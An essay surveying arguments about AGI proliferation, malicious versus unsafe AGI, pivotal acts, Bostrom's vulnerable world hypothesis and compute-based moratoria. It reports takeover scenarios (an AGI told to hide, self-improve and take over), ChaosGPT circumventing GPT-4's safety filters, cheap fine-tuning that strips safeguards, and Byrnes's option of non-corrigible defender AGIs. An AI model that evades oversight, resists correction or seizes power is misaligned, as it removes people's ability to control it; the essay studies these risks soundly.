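# Malicious and Unsafe AGI: Proliferation Risk and the Case for Preparing Defences in Advance

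## The argument that some developers will build dangerous AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers dispute whether any present system qualifies. Much of the writing on the dangers of AGI is about whether the developer of the first one can control it, and what that developer will do with it. A separate argument concerns every AGI after the first. The argument is that once one developer has built AGI, others will be able to build it, copy it or steal it, and a single careless or malicious actor among them could do enormous damage. If that is right, making the first AGI safe would leave much of the problem unsolved. This spread is usually called proliferation, meaning growth in the number of actors who can build, obtain or run a given dangerous capability.

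The argument is more than a decade old. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2014), first circulated as a technical report in 2013, sorted the field's proposals into action by society, external constraints on AGIs, and designs meant to make an AGI safe from within. Most of the survey deals with AGIs that misbehave even though their owners mean well. But Sotala and Yampolskiy close their discussion of the harms with what they call a "frequently forgotten point", that a workable proposal has to ensure that most AGIs, and perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. They also noted that an AGI could be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so there might soon be many of them.

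*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which followed a 2017 workshop in Oxford, discusses deliberate misuse at greater length. It covers only technology that existed then or seemed plausible within five years, so its findings apply to AGI by extrapolation, but the mechanism it describes carries over. Attackers may find powerful hardware costly, but they can get software and scientific findings much more easily, and researchers were already reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. Cheap automation then lets more people afford a given attack. Brundage and colleagues did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

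### The premises

Laid out step by step, the argument has six premises.

1. Someone can build AGI.
2. After the first success, repeating it gets cheaper.
3. As the cost falls, more actors become able to build or obtain AGI.
4. Some of those actors are careless or malicious.
5. One dangerous AGI could do damage that existing defences cannot contain.
6. Adequate defences take longer to build than the capability takes to spread.

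If all six premises hold, someone will eventually release or direct an AGI that does grave harm, and defenders who wait until the capability appears will start too late. The argument fails if any one of the premises is false, and some are less certain than others.

Premise 1 is a forecast. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical claims about existing AI systems, but also forecasts about AGI. They hold today but could fail for AGI, for instance if it needed so much computing power that only a few governments and companies could ever afford it.

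Premise 4 combines a documented fact with a forecast. The fact is that some people want mass death. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released poison in the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The forecast is that such people will be among those who can get hold of an AGI, and the chance that at least one of them will rises with the number of actors who have access.

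Premise 5 is the most speculative because it depends partly on facts about nature that nobody knows. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90 per cent of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea that such technologies exist the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody has found one yet. Nielsen lists engineered viruses and mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise) as candidates, and he thinks AI that speeds up science could uncover others that people would otherwise take centuries to find or never find. The premise does not strictly need a recipe for ruin, though, because Sotala and Yampolskiy count ten million deaths as a catastrophe, and a technology could kill that many people without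 coming close to ending humanity.

Premise 6 compares how fast a capability spreads with how fast a defence can be built. Let the lag L be the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced systems and its appearance in models that others can obtain, and let D be the time it takes to build an adequate defence. Suppose defenders learn of the danger and start work some time w before the capability first appears, with w negative if they find out afterwards. If the capability then spreads without safeguards, they have L + w to prepare, and the defence is ready in time only if D ≤ L + w. Restrictions on AI aim to lengthen L. Preparing in advance increases w, and the case for it is strongest where D is long and hard to shorten.

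There is some reason to think D will often be long. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) observes that society usually meets a new threat with a co-ordinated response, which can move only as fast as the institutions involved. With fire, for example, nobody tries to put guardrails on matches, but by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including materials, building codes and detection. Fire shows that societies can live with a dangerous capability that everyone has, but this defence required changes to the whole built environment. A capability that spreads within a year or two would leave no time for anything on that scale.

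### Unsafe AGI, malicious AGI, and four ways to get one

An unsafe AGI is one whose builder took too little care, so that it may do grave harm the builder did not intend. A malicious AGI is one that its builder or holder deliberately directs to do grave harm. The distinction goes back at least to *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), which sorts dangerous systems by when they become dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or through changes the system makes to itself). *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used this scheme as its starting framework.

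Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent AI the worst kind and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every flaw that a careless one would leave in by accident. He also pointed out that systems designed to be dangerous are not addressed by a common reply to warnings about AI, which is that the predicted dangers are side effects that good engineering may avoid. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) concludes that a safety mechanism does not count as functioning if it cannot resist malevolent people.

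This ranking considers what a malicious designer could do, but not who is likely to have the means. The organisations best able to build AGI may simply be in a hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues think recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. In their example, several research groups each have an AI system with advanced biological skills. Most decide that publishing theirs would be too risky, but one group, excited by the medical benefits, publishes anyway. The most optimistic group has then decided for everyone, and although none of the groups meant any harm, a stranger who does can download the system.

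The two kinds are also harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Yampolskiy noted that an AI that faithfully enforces one society's values may look malevolent to another, and that someone will have to decide what separates a malevolent AI from an incrementally better military weapon.

An actor can obtain a dangerous AGI in four ways. The most demanding is to train one. Training takes expertise, data and a great deal of computing power (compute), so at first only frontier developers, those building the most capable systems of the day, can do it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

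A second way to build dangerous AGI is to start from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Anyone can download such a model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, to add abilities or remove safeguards at a small fraction of the original cost. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues, in which only a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. The result is good evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have gone on to make a weapon, since a weapon-maker needs more than advice.

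If a developer keeps the weights private, an actor can try to steal them. Yampolskiy noted that hackers, including government intelligence agencies, commonly get into unfinished software projects and alter or steal the source code. Finally, an actor can misuse a system that someone else runs, without needing the weights. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project got around the model's safety filters and set it up as an autonomous agent, ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity". Hendrycks and colleagues report that ChaosGPT gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. It could not plan over long periods, break into computers or spread. The episode shows how quickly someone will give an AI that instruction, seriously or not, but provides little evidence of what a capable system would have done with it.

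Who can intervene depends on which of these routes an actor takes. A company that hosts a system can watch for misuse and cut off the user. It permanently loses that ability once the weights are published or stolen, and it never has it over an actor who trains an AGI from scratch.

### Why solving alignment does not answer the argument

Alignment means making an AI do what its operator intends. A full solution would help greatly with unsafe AGI, provided that every developer used it. It would not help with malicious AGI, where the operator intends harm, and it might even make that problem worse. Someone who wants to use AGI for extortion or conquest needs it to obey. As long as nobody knows how to control an AGI reliably, the risk of losing control gives that person a reason to hold back, and solving alignment would remove that reason.

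Nielsen has developed this argument at greatest length. He writes about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world, so his claims about its power are less certain to apply to an AGI that only matches skilled people. His first example is a doomsday cult member who asks an ASI to design and help release a deadly virus. Developers already train their systems to refuse such requests, with some success, but Nielsen doubts that this can last. Developers disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and militaries and many open-source groups are unlikely to accept a sanitised system. Techniques that make a model safer also make it cheaper to build a less safe one. If a safe model's weights are available, fine-tuning can remove its safeguards.

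He thinks these points stem from an asymmetry. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear target defined by the world itself, whereas guardrails depend on a shifting social consensus about what to forbid. Knowledge that cures is also closely related to knowledge that kills. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern semiconductors and molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. He concludes that alignment is "intrinsically an unstable situation, ripe for proliferation". He also argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. He gives no estimate of the size of that effect, and this argument is the weaker part of his case. His claim that a few well-behaved systems cannot protect anyone from the badly behaved ones does not depend on it.

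The objection Nielsen rates highest is that people have always let innovation run and dealt with problems as they arose, through regulation, policing and treaties, and that thousands of technologies have turned out tolerably that way. This objection does not concern alignment. Nielsen agrees that the approach will keep working in the short term, but he worries that it assumes capabilities will improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt, which brings the dispute back to premise 6. He also concedes that intuitions about the vulnerable world hypothesis differ widely with people's training and that a few examples rarely change them. By 2026 he preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, which changes with technology and institutions, rather than whether the hypothesis is true.

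One reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *ASI existential risk*, defended alignment, objecting that the kind of defences Nielsen favours only buy time, whereas an aligned ASI could be far more reliable than human institutions and so provide a stable, lasting solution. This may be right, but the aligned ASI would have to protect the world against all the others. Obeying a well-meaning operator would not be enough, because the ASI would also have to come first, or at least early, and have both the power and the permission to restrain what others build. In 2015 Yampolskiy considered a similar hope, that a single benevolent superintelligence would prevent later malevolent ones. He judged that this might work but was very likely to fail, because the wrong system might come first or the benevolent one might not be capable enough.

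### Bergal's scenario and Kokotajlo's objection

The order in which safe and unsafe systems arrive is the subject of a short piece by Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*. She describes a class of scenarios in which a very large number of people can build dangerous, unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thinks this particularly likely under four conditions:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
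- Software holds back AI progress more than compute does.
- The compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI.
- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, so that nobody gains a considerable lead. Their information security may be bad, or outsiders may go to extremes, such as extorting researchers, to get what they want.

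The first condition creates the gap between unsafe and safe AGI, and the others imply that some developers will build the unsafe kind. The second and third conditions can partly substitute for each other. If good ideas are the bottleneck, anyone who learns them can proceed. If compute matters more, the scenario can still happen, but only once individuals can afford enough compute.

Bergal also describes a variant in which someone builds safe AGI first, but it lacks the defensive advantage to protect against the unsafe AGI that others create soon afterwards. This case is harder for anyone who relies on alignment, because the world is still in danger even though alignment has, by assumption, succeeded.

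Bergal based her reasons on machine learning as she saw it in 2020. Large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams followed close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organisations could keep their software from a motivated and well-resourced thief. Norms of openness were strong, and companies had a reason to respect them because secrecy makes it harder to recruit talented people. This evidence concerns how ideas spread in a research field, and Bergal calls her step from there to AGI an extrapolation. She was not sure that the scenario was meaningfully distinct from others or that researchers had neglected it, though she had the impression that they paid more attention to bad incentives among a few actors, such as arms races. She asked for feedback on whether to take the many-builders case seriously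 and on what might make it less likely, suggesting heavy investment in information security and secrecy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast AI 2027, objected that the first AGI will change everything before many people can build one. He accepted that costs fall and that bad actors exist, but denied that the world in which thousands of people could build AGI will look anything like the present one. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already described three ways such an abrupt change might happen: a conceptual breakthrough lets AGIs run on far less hardware, AGIs design ever faster hardware, or AGIs become intelligent enough to improve their own software at an accelerating rate. If something like this happens within months of the first AGI, the identity and safety of that first system matter far more than how many people could have built later ones.

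The reply to Kokotajlo is that progress may be gradual. AGI may arrive through a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last and each soon imitated, so that no developer gets far enough ahead to remake the world before others catch up. Bergal's observation that small teams trail closely behind large ones is consistent with this, but it cannot settle the matter, because Kokotajlo's claim is about what happens once AI systems can do the research themselves. Her variant of the argument also suggests that the first AGI could transform the economy and the sciences and still leave everyone open to attack, unless its holder sets out to prevent that. Kokotajlo's objection is therefore strongest when it includes an account of how the first holder would protect everybody else.

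### Four answers and four questions

People who take the argument seriously have responded in four ways. Some want to stop anyone from building further AGI, either through agreement among states or through a pivotal act, a decisive step by which the first holder of AGI shuts out the rest. Others want to keep AGI with a few careful developers. This combines nonproliferation (policy that keeps a dangerous capability from reaching more actors) with safety-first development, in which tests, security and safeguards must be adequate before a developer trains a system further or releases it. A third group expects AGI to spread anyway and focuses on adaptation, meaning changes in society that reduce the harm from a capability once it is widespread, which they want to begin before AGI arrives. A fourth would rely on open models and ordinary safeguards, because they think the danger is smaller or that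 concentration of power is worse. The choice among these depends on how fast a capability spreads from the frontier to everyone else, and on who would misuse AGI and how much uplift (extra success compared with tools such as a search engine) it would give them. It also depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed for a successful attack compared with those needed to prevent or withstand it, and on whether anybody can enforce a restriction on building or sharing AGI.

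## The case for stopping further AGI from being built

People who want to stop further AGI from being built generally accept that good defences would help, but they doubt that any defence would be good enough once dangerous AGI is widespread. If a single successful attack could end civilisation, defenders would have to stop every attack for as long as people could build such systems, and the only reliable protection would be to prevent dangerous AGI from being built at all. On this view D, the time it takes to build an adequate defence, has no finite value, so starting earlier does not help.

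### Why good AGIs might not stop bad ones

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2022) concluded in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs, even powerful ones, would fail to stop dangerous ones in many scenarios. He was examining the hope that well-behaved AGIs would do the defending, since they should outnumber the dangerous ones and have far more compute if most holders of AGI mean well.

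One reason to stop further AGI from being built is that attack may be easier than defence. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) reports that Byrnes focuses on attacks that misaligned AGIs might make soon after AGI arrives, before anyone has hardened society and its networks, and especially on attacks that set off a full nuclear exchange. Such a nuclear attack would use weapons that already exist, and a defender with a hundred times the attacker's resources could not undo the result. People disagree about whether attackers have a similar advantage in other fields.

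Byrnes also doubts that people would trust good AGIs enough to let them defend anybody. Few governments would let an AGI search other people's computers or disable a data centre that it found suspicious, particularly if nobody could verify that the AGI was good. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) makes the related point that the law binds a defensive AI but not an attacking one. Protecting every target also takes more resources than attacking one. If some attacks cannot be stopped once they are under way, the defender has to act before the bad AGI exists, which means interfering with projects that have not yet harmed anyone.

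Byrnes thinks that the usual remedies (better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society) are unlikely to solve these problems, which leaves him with three extreme options. The first is to forcibly prevent the creation of any AGI. The second is to put friendly AGIs in charge of defence and make them non-corrigible, so that nobody could correct them or switch them off. The third is to build a massive defence system against all AGIs after one of them has caused a catastrophe. The second option avoids the problem of trust by removing the need for human approval, but it would make any mistake in those AGIs' values permanent. The third works only if enough of civilisation survives the catastrophe to learn from it.

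He does not expect any of this to happen. Safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous. He therefore argues that something drastic would be necessary, but offers little hope that anyone could do it. The point about trust seems to me the strongest part of the case because it does not rest on guesses about future weapons.

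### Herd's game between obedient AGIs

Byrnes's argument is mostly about AGIs that nobody controls. Herd instead assumes that alignment has succeeded, at least in the sense that AGIs do what their holders tell them. He thinks developers will aim for obedience because it looks easier than giving an AGI good values of its own, and because people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to other people's.

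Herd also expects progress to be gradual, so that the first AGI will not be strong enough to shut down every rival at once. Its holder would have to sabotage existing projects and then watch the whole world for new ones. That could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try. If they do nothing, more AGIs will be built, each capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it can make itself more intelligent and use that intelligence to improve itself again. Eventually someone will tell their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. He doubts that better network security would prevent this, because the AGI could grow stronger undetected and attack only once it had found a method that would work.

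Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if nobody did. People who play repeatedly can often sustain cooperation because they can punish a betrayal in the next round. Herd's game has only one round, since a successful first strike leaves nobody able to retaliate.

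The comparison fits some holders better than others. Someone who wants sole control of the future gains by striking, no matter what the others intend. Someone who prefers to share a peaceful world gains by striking only if they expect another holder to do it first, and reassurance might keep such people at peace. But it has to work on every holder, every year. Herd gives no figures, but suppose each holder had a 1 per cent chance of striking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all N hold back for a year would be 0.99^N, which is 91 per cent for nine holders and 37 per cent for a hundred. The chance of nine holders going ten years without a strike would be 40 per cent.

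Herd's greatest fear is that the future may go to the least scrupulous holder of AGI. Decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so they will tend to put off an aggressive move even when it could win. Someone with more selfish plans will hesitate less. Herd thinks the result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

One commenter replied that two of Herd's claims conflict. The first attacker can win for good only if they can stop everyone else from building a rival AGI, which is a pivotal act. If that is feasible, a well-meaning AGI holder could do it early. Herd agreed that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but answered that a pivotal act can be feasible and still be bloody and dangerous, so good people may delay it until a worse person acts.

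This answer works only if a strike would usually succeed but have consequences that only the unscrupulous would accept. If a strike were easy and harmless, a well-meaning holder of AGI would have little reason to wait, and if it were nearly impossible, nobody would win by attempting one. Herd later moved some way towards his critic's view, concluding that the danger is so obvious that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before it spreads, even at some risk.

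Other commenters disputed the premises. One thought that only biotechnology gave attackers a comparable advantage. Another pointed out that every major holder would have superhuman advice, and that an AGI which foresaw a disaster should warn its holder and suggest a cooperative way out. A third argued that more holders could mean more deterrence, since everyone else would ally against an aggressor. The advice would help holders who want to avoid a war, but it would do little to restrain someone who wants one. Deterrence requires the others to know who attacked and to survive long enough to respond, and secret preparation is meant to prevent both. Herd himself thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent systems might coexist for a while, as the nine nuclear states have, though not indefinitely.

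### When would a pivotal act be necessary?

Eli Tyre set out the assumptions behind this kind of reasoning in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*. He considers a world in which no developer is ever far ahead of the next, and asks what would have to be true of conflict there for a pivotal act to be necessary. There must be some way of attacking that meets two requirements:

- Either attack is easier than defence, or a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in material resources.
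- The attacker can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

Nuclear weapons meet the first requirement, since nobody can do much about a launch except threaten to retaliate. They largely fail the second because they need scarce uranium and complicated processing, which is why states have been able to limit them to about nine countries. If every dangerous technology were as expensive and conspicuous, states could ban the weapons without restricting AGI, although they would have to foresee each weapon before an AGI invented it.

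Tyre thinks both requirements probably hold, because the attacker chooses the area of attack and may need only one where the defender is weak. As an invented example, suppose there were twenty possible areas, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of favouring the defender. The chance that all twenty did would be 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. Tyre adds that every new generation of AI could open further areas, so a favourable balance might last only months.

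A reader objected that this proves too much. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine, and still failed to overrun it. German submarines nearly closed the Atlantic to Allied shipping in the First World War, but closing it would not have won the war. Tyre was unsure how to answer, and suggested that aggressors usually want to conquer a country rather than annihilate it, and that one-sided conflicts seldom last long enough for people to remember them. The first suggestion has some force for malicious AGI, where the aim may be annihilation. But the objection shows that an advantage in one area need not decide the whole conflict, and Tyre's argument requires an area where it does.

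### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The general version of the argument comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a future one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

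The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to make serious crimes almost impossible, and they have no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people act from self-interest, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

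He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so, for instance because whoever strikes first survives.
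- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the total is devastating.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, so that people who were well coordinated would still use it and destroy themselves by accident.

Widespread malicious AGI would be what Bostrom calls a Type 1 vulnerability if it made mass destruction easy enough. Herd's game adds a Type 2a vulnerability, because the holders in it have reasons to strike first, and Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might create such reasons. A developer who releases an unsafe AGI for fear of losing a race also fits Type 2a, because Bostrom includes risks that people take under competitive pressure.

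Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would not help much with Type 1. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of such people would then prevent disaster only if the number required is between half the old total and the old total. If the possibilities span k orders of magnitude, the chance of this is log₁₀(2)/k, or about a tenth for k = 3 and a twentieth for k = 6. This matches Bostrom's estimate that halving the number would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

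Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, although one alone would be enough for some vulnerabilities. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would have to stop states from attacking one another and compel unwilling states to police their own citizens. He adds that the world may have to build these capacities in advance, because a catastrophe could come with only hours or days of warning.

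None of this establishes that the world is vulnerable, and Bostrom regards the question as open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the world is not vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making "easy nukes" scenarios more likely and warned against relying too much on governance. Bostrom has little hope of stopping technology in general, and thinks that doing so would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour holding back particularly dangerous lines of work while protective ones catch up. A ban on AGI would be a large-scale example of this. It has one advantage over a ban on easy nuclear weapons, because frontier training still needs specialised chips, whereas the glass and metal needed for such weapons are everywhere.

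### A pivotal act by one holder

If further AGI must be prevented, the holder of the first one could do it alone, without anyone's agreement. The physicist Anthony Aguirre explains why this is so dangerous in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. He thinks a race to AGI can end in only four ways: the racers stop, one of them wins and stops the others, they destroy one another's capacity to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, the first to get AGI must also disempower the others, since they will otherwise soon have it too. Rival governments, some of them with nuclear weapons, can foresee this, so they would have strong reasons to seize or destroy the leader's project as it approached AGI. Aguirre thinks this could begin with sabotage and end in a catastrophic war.

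Such a war could start without a real AGI. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that states might launch pre-emptive strikes merely because they believe a rival is making progress. However, one of Herd's commenters noted that the United States did not block the Soviet atomic project while it alone had the bomb, even though doing so might have preserved its monopoly. This suggests that governments may hold back from preventive war, which makes escalation less certain but also makes a pivotal act less likely. The commenter thought companies were even less likely to attempt a pivotal act, because it would be illegal and companies generally obey the law.

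*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that the case for forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects is flawed, and that the idea harms the institutions that adopt it. A laboratory that openly planned to disable its competitors would likely give them a reason to hurry and governments a reason to intervene.

If the act succeeded without a war, whoever carried it out would hold more power than anyone ever has, perhaps permanently. Past rulers have faced rivals abroad and rebellions at home, but the means of stopping every AGI project on Earth, which include constant monitoring and the ability to override governments, could also be used to suppress political opposition. Bostrom points out that a world government captured by a bad ideology could prevent anyone from trying an alternative, so nobody would learn that a better one existed. Even well-meaning holders of this power would have made the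 decision for everybody, and could later change their minds or lose control to someone worse.

Defenders of pivotal acts have two replies. The first is that preventing others from building AGI is a much smaller aim than ruling the world, and may be easier. But the holder would still have the power to rule the world, even if it never used that power. The second reply, from Herd, is that letting AGI spread also ends with one person in permanent control, and probably a worse one. If his game is right, refusing to concentrate power early only changes who ends up with it. This reply depends on his claim that the first attacker wins. If several holders could deter one another for a long time, a pivotal act would create the monopoly it was supposed to prevent.

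### A coalition of states

States could reduce both dangers by acting together. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes that they develop advanced AI in a shared programme under multilateral oversight that each of them can verify. It argues that nobody will recognise when AI becomes decisive until afterwards, so states that fear permanent subordination have a reason to strike early. A state with a share in the programme has less to fear from its success. Herd also has some hope for a collective pivotal act by a few AGI holders with similar values. He would have them share the benefits widely so that other governments accept a ban on further development. In a later comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, he wrote that nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover is probably the only strategy that will work in the long term.

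A coalition makes it harder for one member to abuse the power, because the others can object. It does not protect people and states outside it, and the members may have more in common with one another than with their own citizens. Bostrom's worry about a single point of failure also applies. The coalition would also have to prevent its members from improving an AGI in secret, or it would reproduce Herd's game with fewer players.

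### A moratorium before anyone has AGI

The remaining route is to stop before AGI exists, while no one yet has the power to impose their will through it. Draft treaties for this existed by 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published it as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They are mainly concerned about an AI escaping human control, but they count misuse among the risks that a halt would reduce. They want the halt to take effect before anyone builds an AGI that could automate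 AI research.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. The draft limits the number of arithmetical operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. Training above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research that would make AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it, since such research would let developers do more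 with the permitted compute.

Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories could enforce these rules with sanctions, asset freezes and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The danger of war therefore remains. MIRI replies that states which understood the threat might attack anyway, and that the agreement gives them inspections and a way to settle disputes first. This argument is reasonable for a small holdout but much less convincing if the state that leaves is the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

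Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and ending the American lead. If the will does emerge, MIRI expects it to come from a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger. It suggests that the two countries begin with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The history Bostrom recounts is discouraging, since both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them and decades of effort still produced only limited disarmament.

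The draft would also require a lot of surveillance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. At first the burden would fall mainly on companies and laboratories. Signatories would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. MIRI equates this to the computing power of about 50 to 160 ordinary personal computers. But as training methods improved, a dangerous AI would take less compute to train, and the limits would have to fall too. The moratorium would begin with a few hundred data centres, but if households ever had enough compute to train a dangerous AI, enforcement would mean watching ordinary people's computers, which would be close to Bostrom's panopticon.

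## The case for keeping AGI in a few careful hands

A moratorium needs the consent of every government that could build AGI, and a pivotal act needs somebody willing to risk a war. People who expect neither often settle for the less demanding aim of restricting the most dangerous capabilities to a small number of accountable developers. They usually add that the leading developers should put safety first and use their lead to hold a system back while they test and secure it. The two claims depend on each other, because restricting AGI to a few developers does little good if they are careless, and a careful developer achieves little if anyone can copy its system a few months later.

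### Three levers against rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) state the first claim most fully in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the very capabilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger it. Like Aguirre, they think rivals would attack a government project that sought a monopoly on superintelligence, and they expect this threat to deter great powers from trying. The attack could be a cyberattack or, as a last resort, a missile strike. Their plan would therefore leave AGI in the hands of several competing states and their companies.

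Deterrence works less well on what Hendrycks and colleagues call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, because their behaviour is harder to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting these actors' capabilities directly, as nuclear nonproliferation does. A bomb needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), so governments license exports of it, measure shipments before and after transit, and tell their allies about suspicious buyers. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can control advanced AI chips in a similar way. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and point out that few companies can make the chips.

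Their first lever, compute security, means knowing where every high-end chip is. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and would have to report resales. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, helped by tamper-evident cameras. The chips could estimate their location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if they crossed a border without permission. None of this has to be perfect, because the aim is to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain.

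Information security protects model weights and research ideas. Its measures range from the mundane, such as giving access only to staff who need it, to the political, such as an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The third lever is safeguards on the systems that companies offer to the public. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that a virologist with a legitimate need can get help that an anonymous account cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments test these safeguards and that a developer be presumed partly liable if someone uses its system to cause great harm.

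Proponents expect rival states to cooperate on limiting access to AGI out of self-preservation, since a great power gives up nothing by keeping an AI with a virologist's skills away from terrorists. The United States worked with the Soviet Union and China to control nuclear, biological and chemical arms, and after the Soviet collapse it started the Nunn–Lugar programme to help contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia.

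That argument is persuasive for groups that every great power fears. It is less persuasive for an armed group that one power supports against another. The small pariah states have no reason to share the interest, since the policy is aimed at them. Companies that trail the frontier may also want to publish their weights for commercial reasons, and their governments would have to stop them before there had been any disaster to justify doing so.

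### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison with uranium holds best for hardware. Chips are physical objects that are hard to manufacture, and frontier developers concentrate them in large data centres. Inspectors can check the chips in a data centre against an inventory, and smugglers have to physically move them. Chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium, because designers can build controls into them.

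The analogy between chips and uranium fails once training has finished. Stolen uranium leaves a gap in the stock and makes a limited number of bombs, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the original. The owner may notice nothing, and the thief can make as many further copies as they like. Stolen weights also contain the results of the whole training run, so the thief skips the step for which controlled chips mattered most, whereas a stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium. Running the model still takes chips, though far fewer than training it did. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare such information to a bioweapon "cookbook", which nobody can withdraw after publication.

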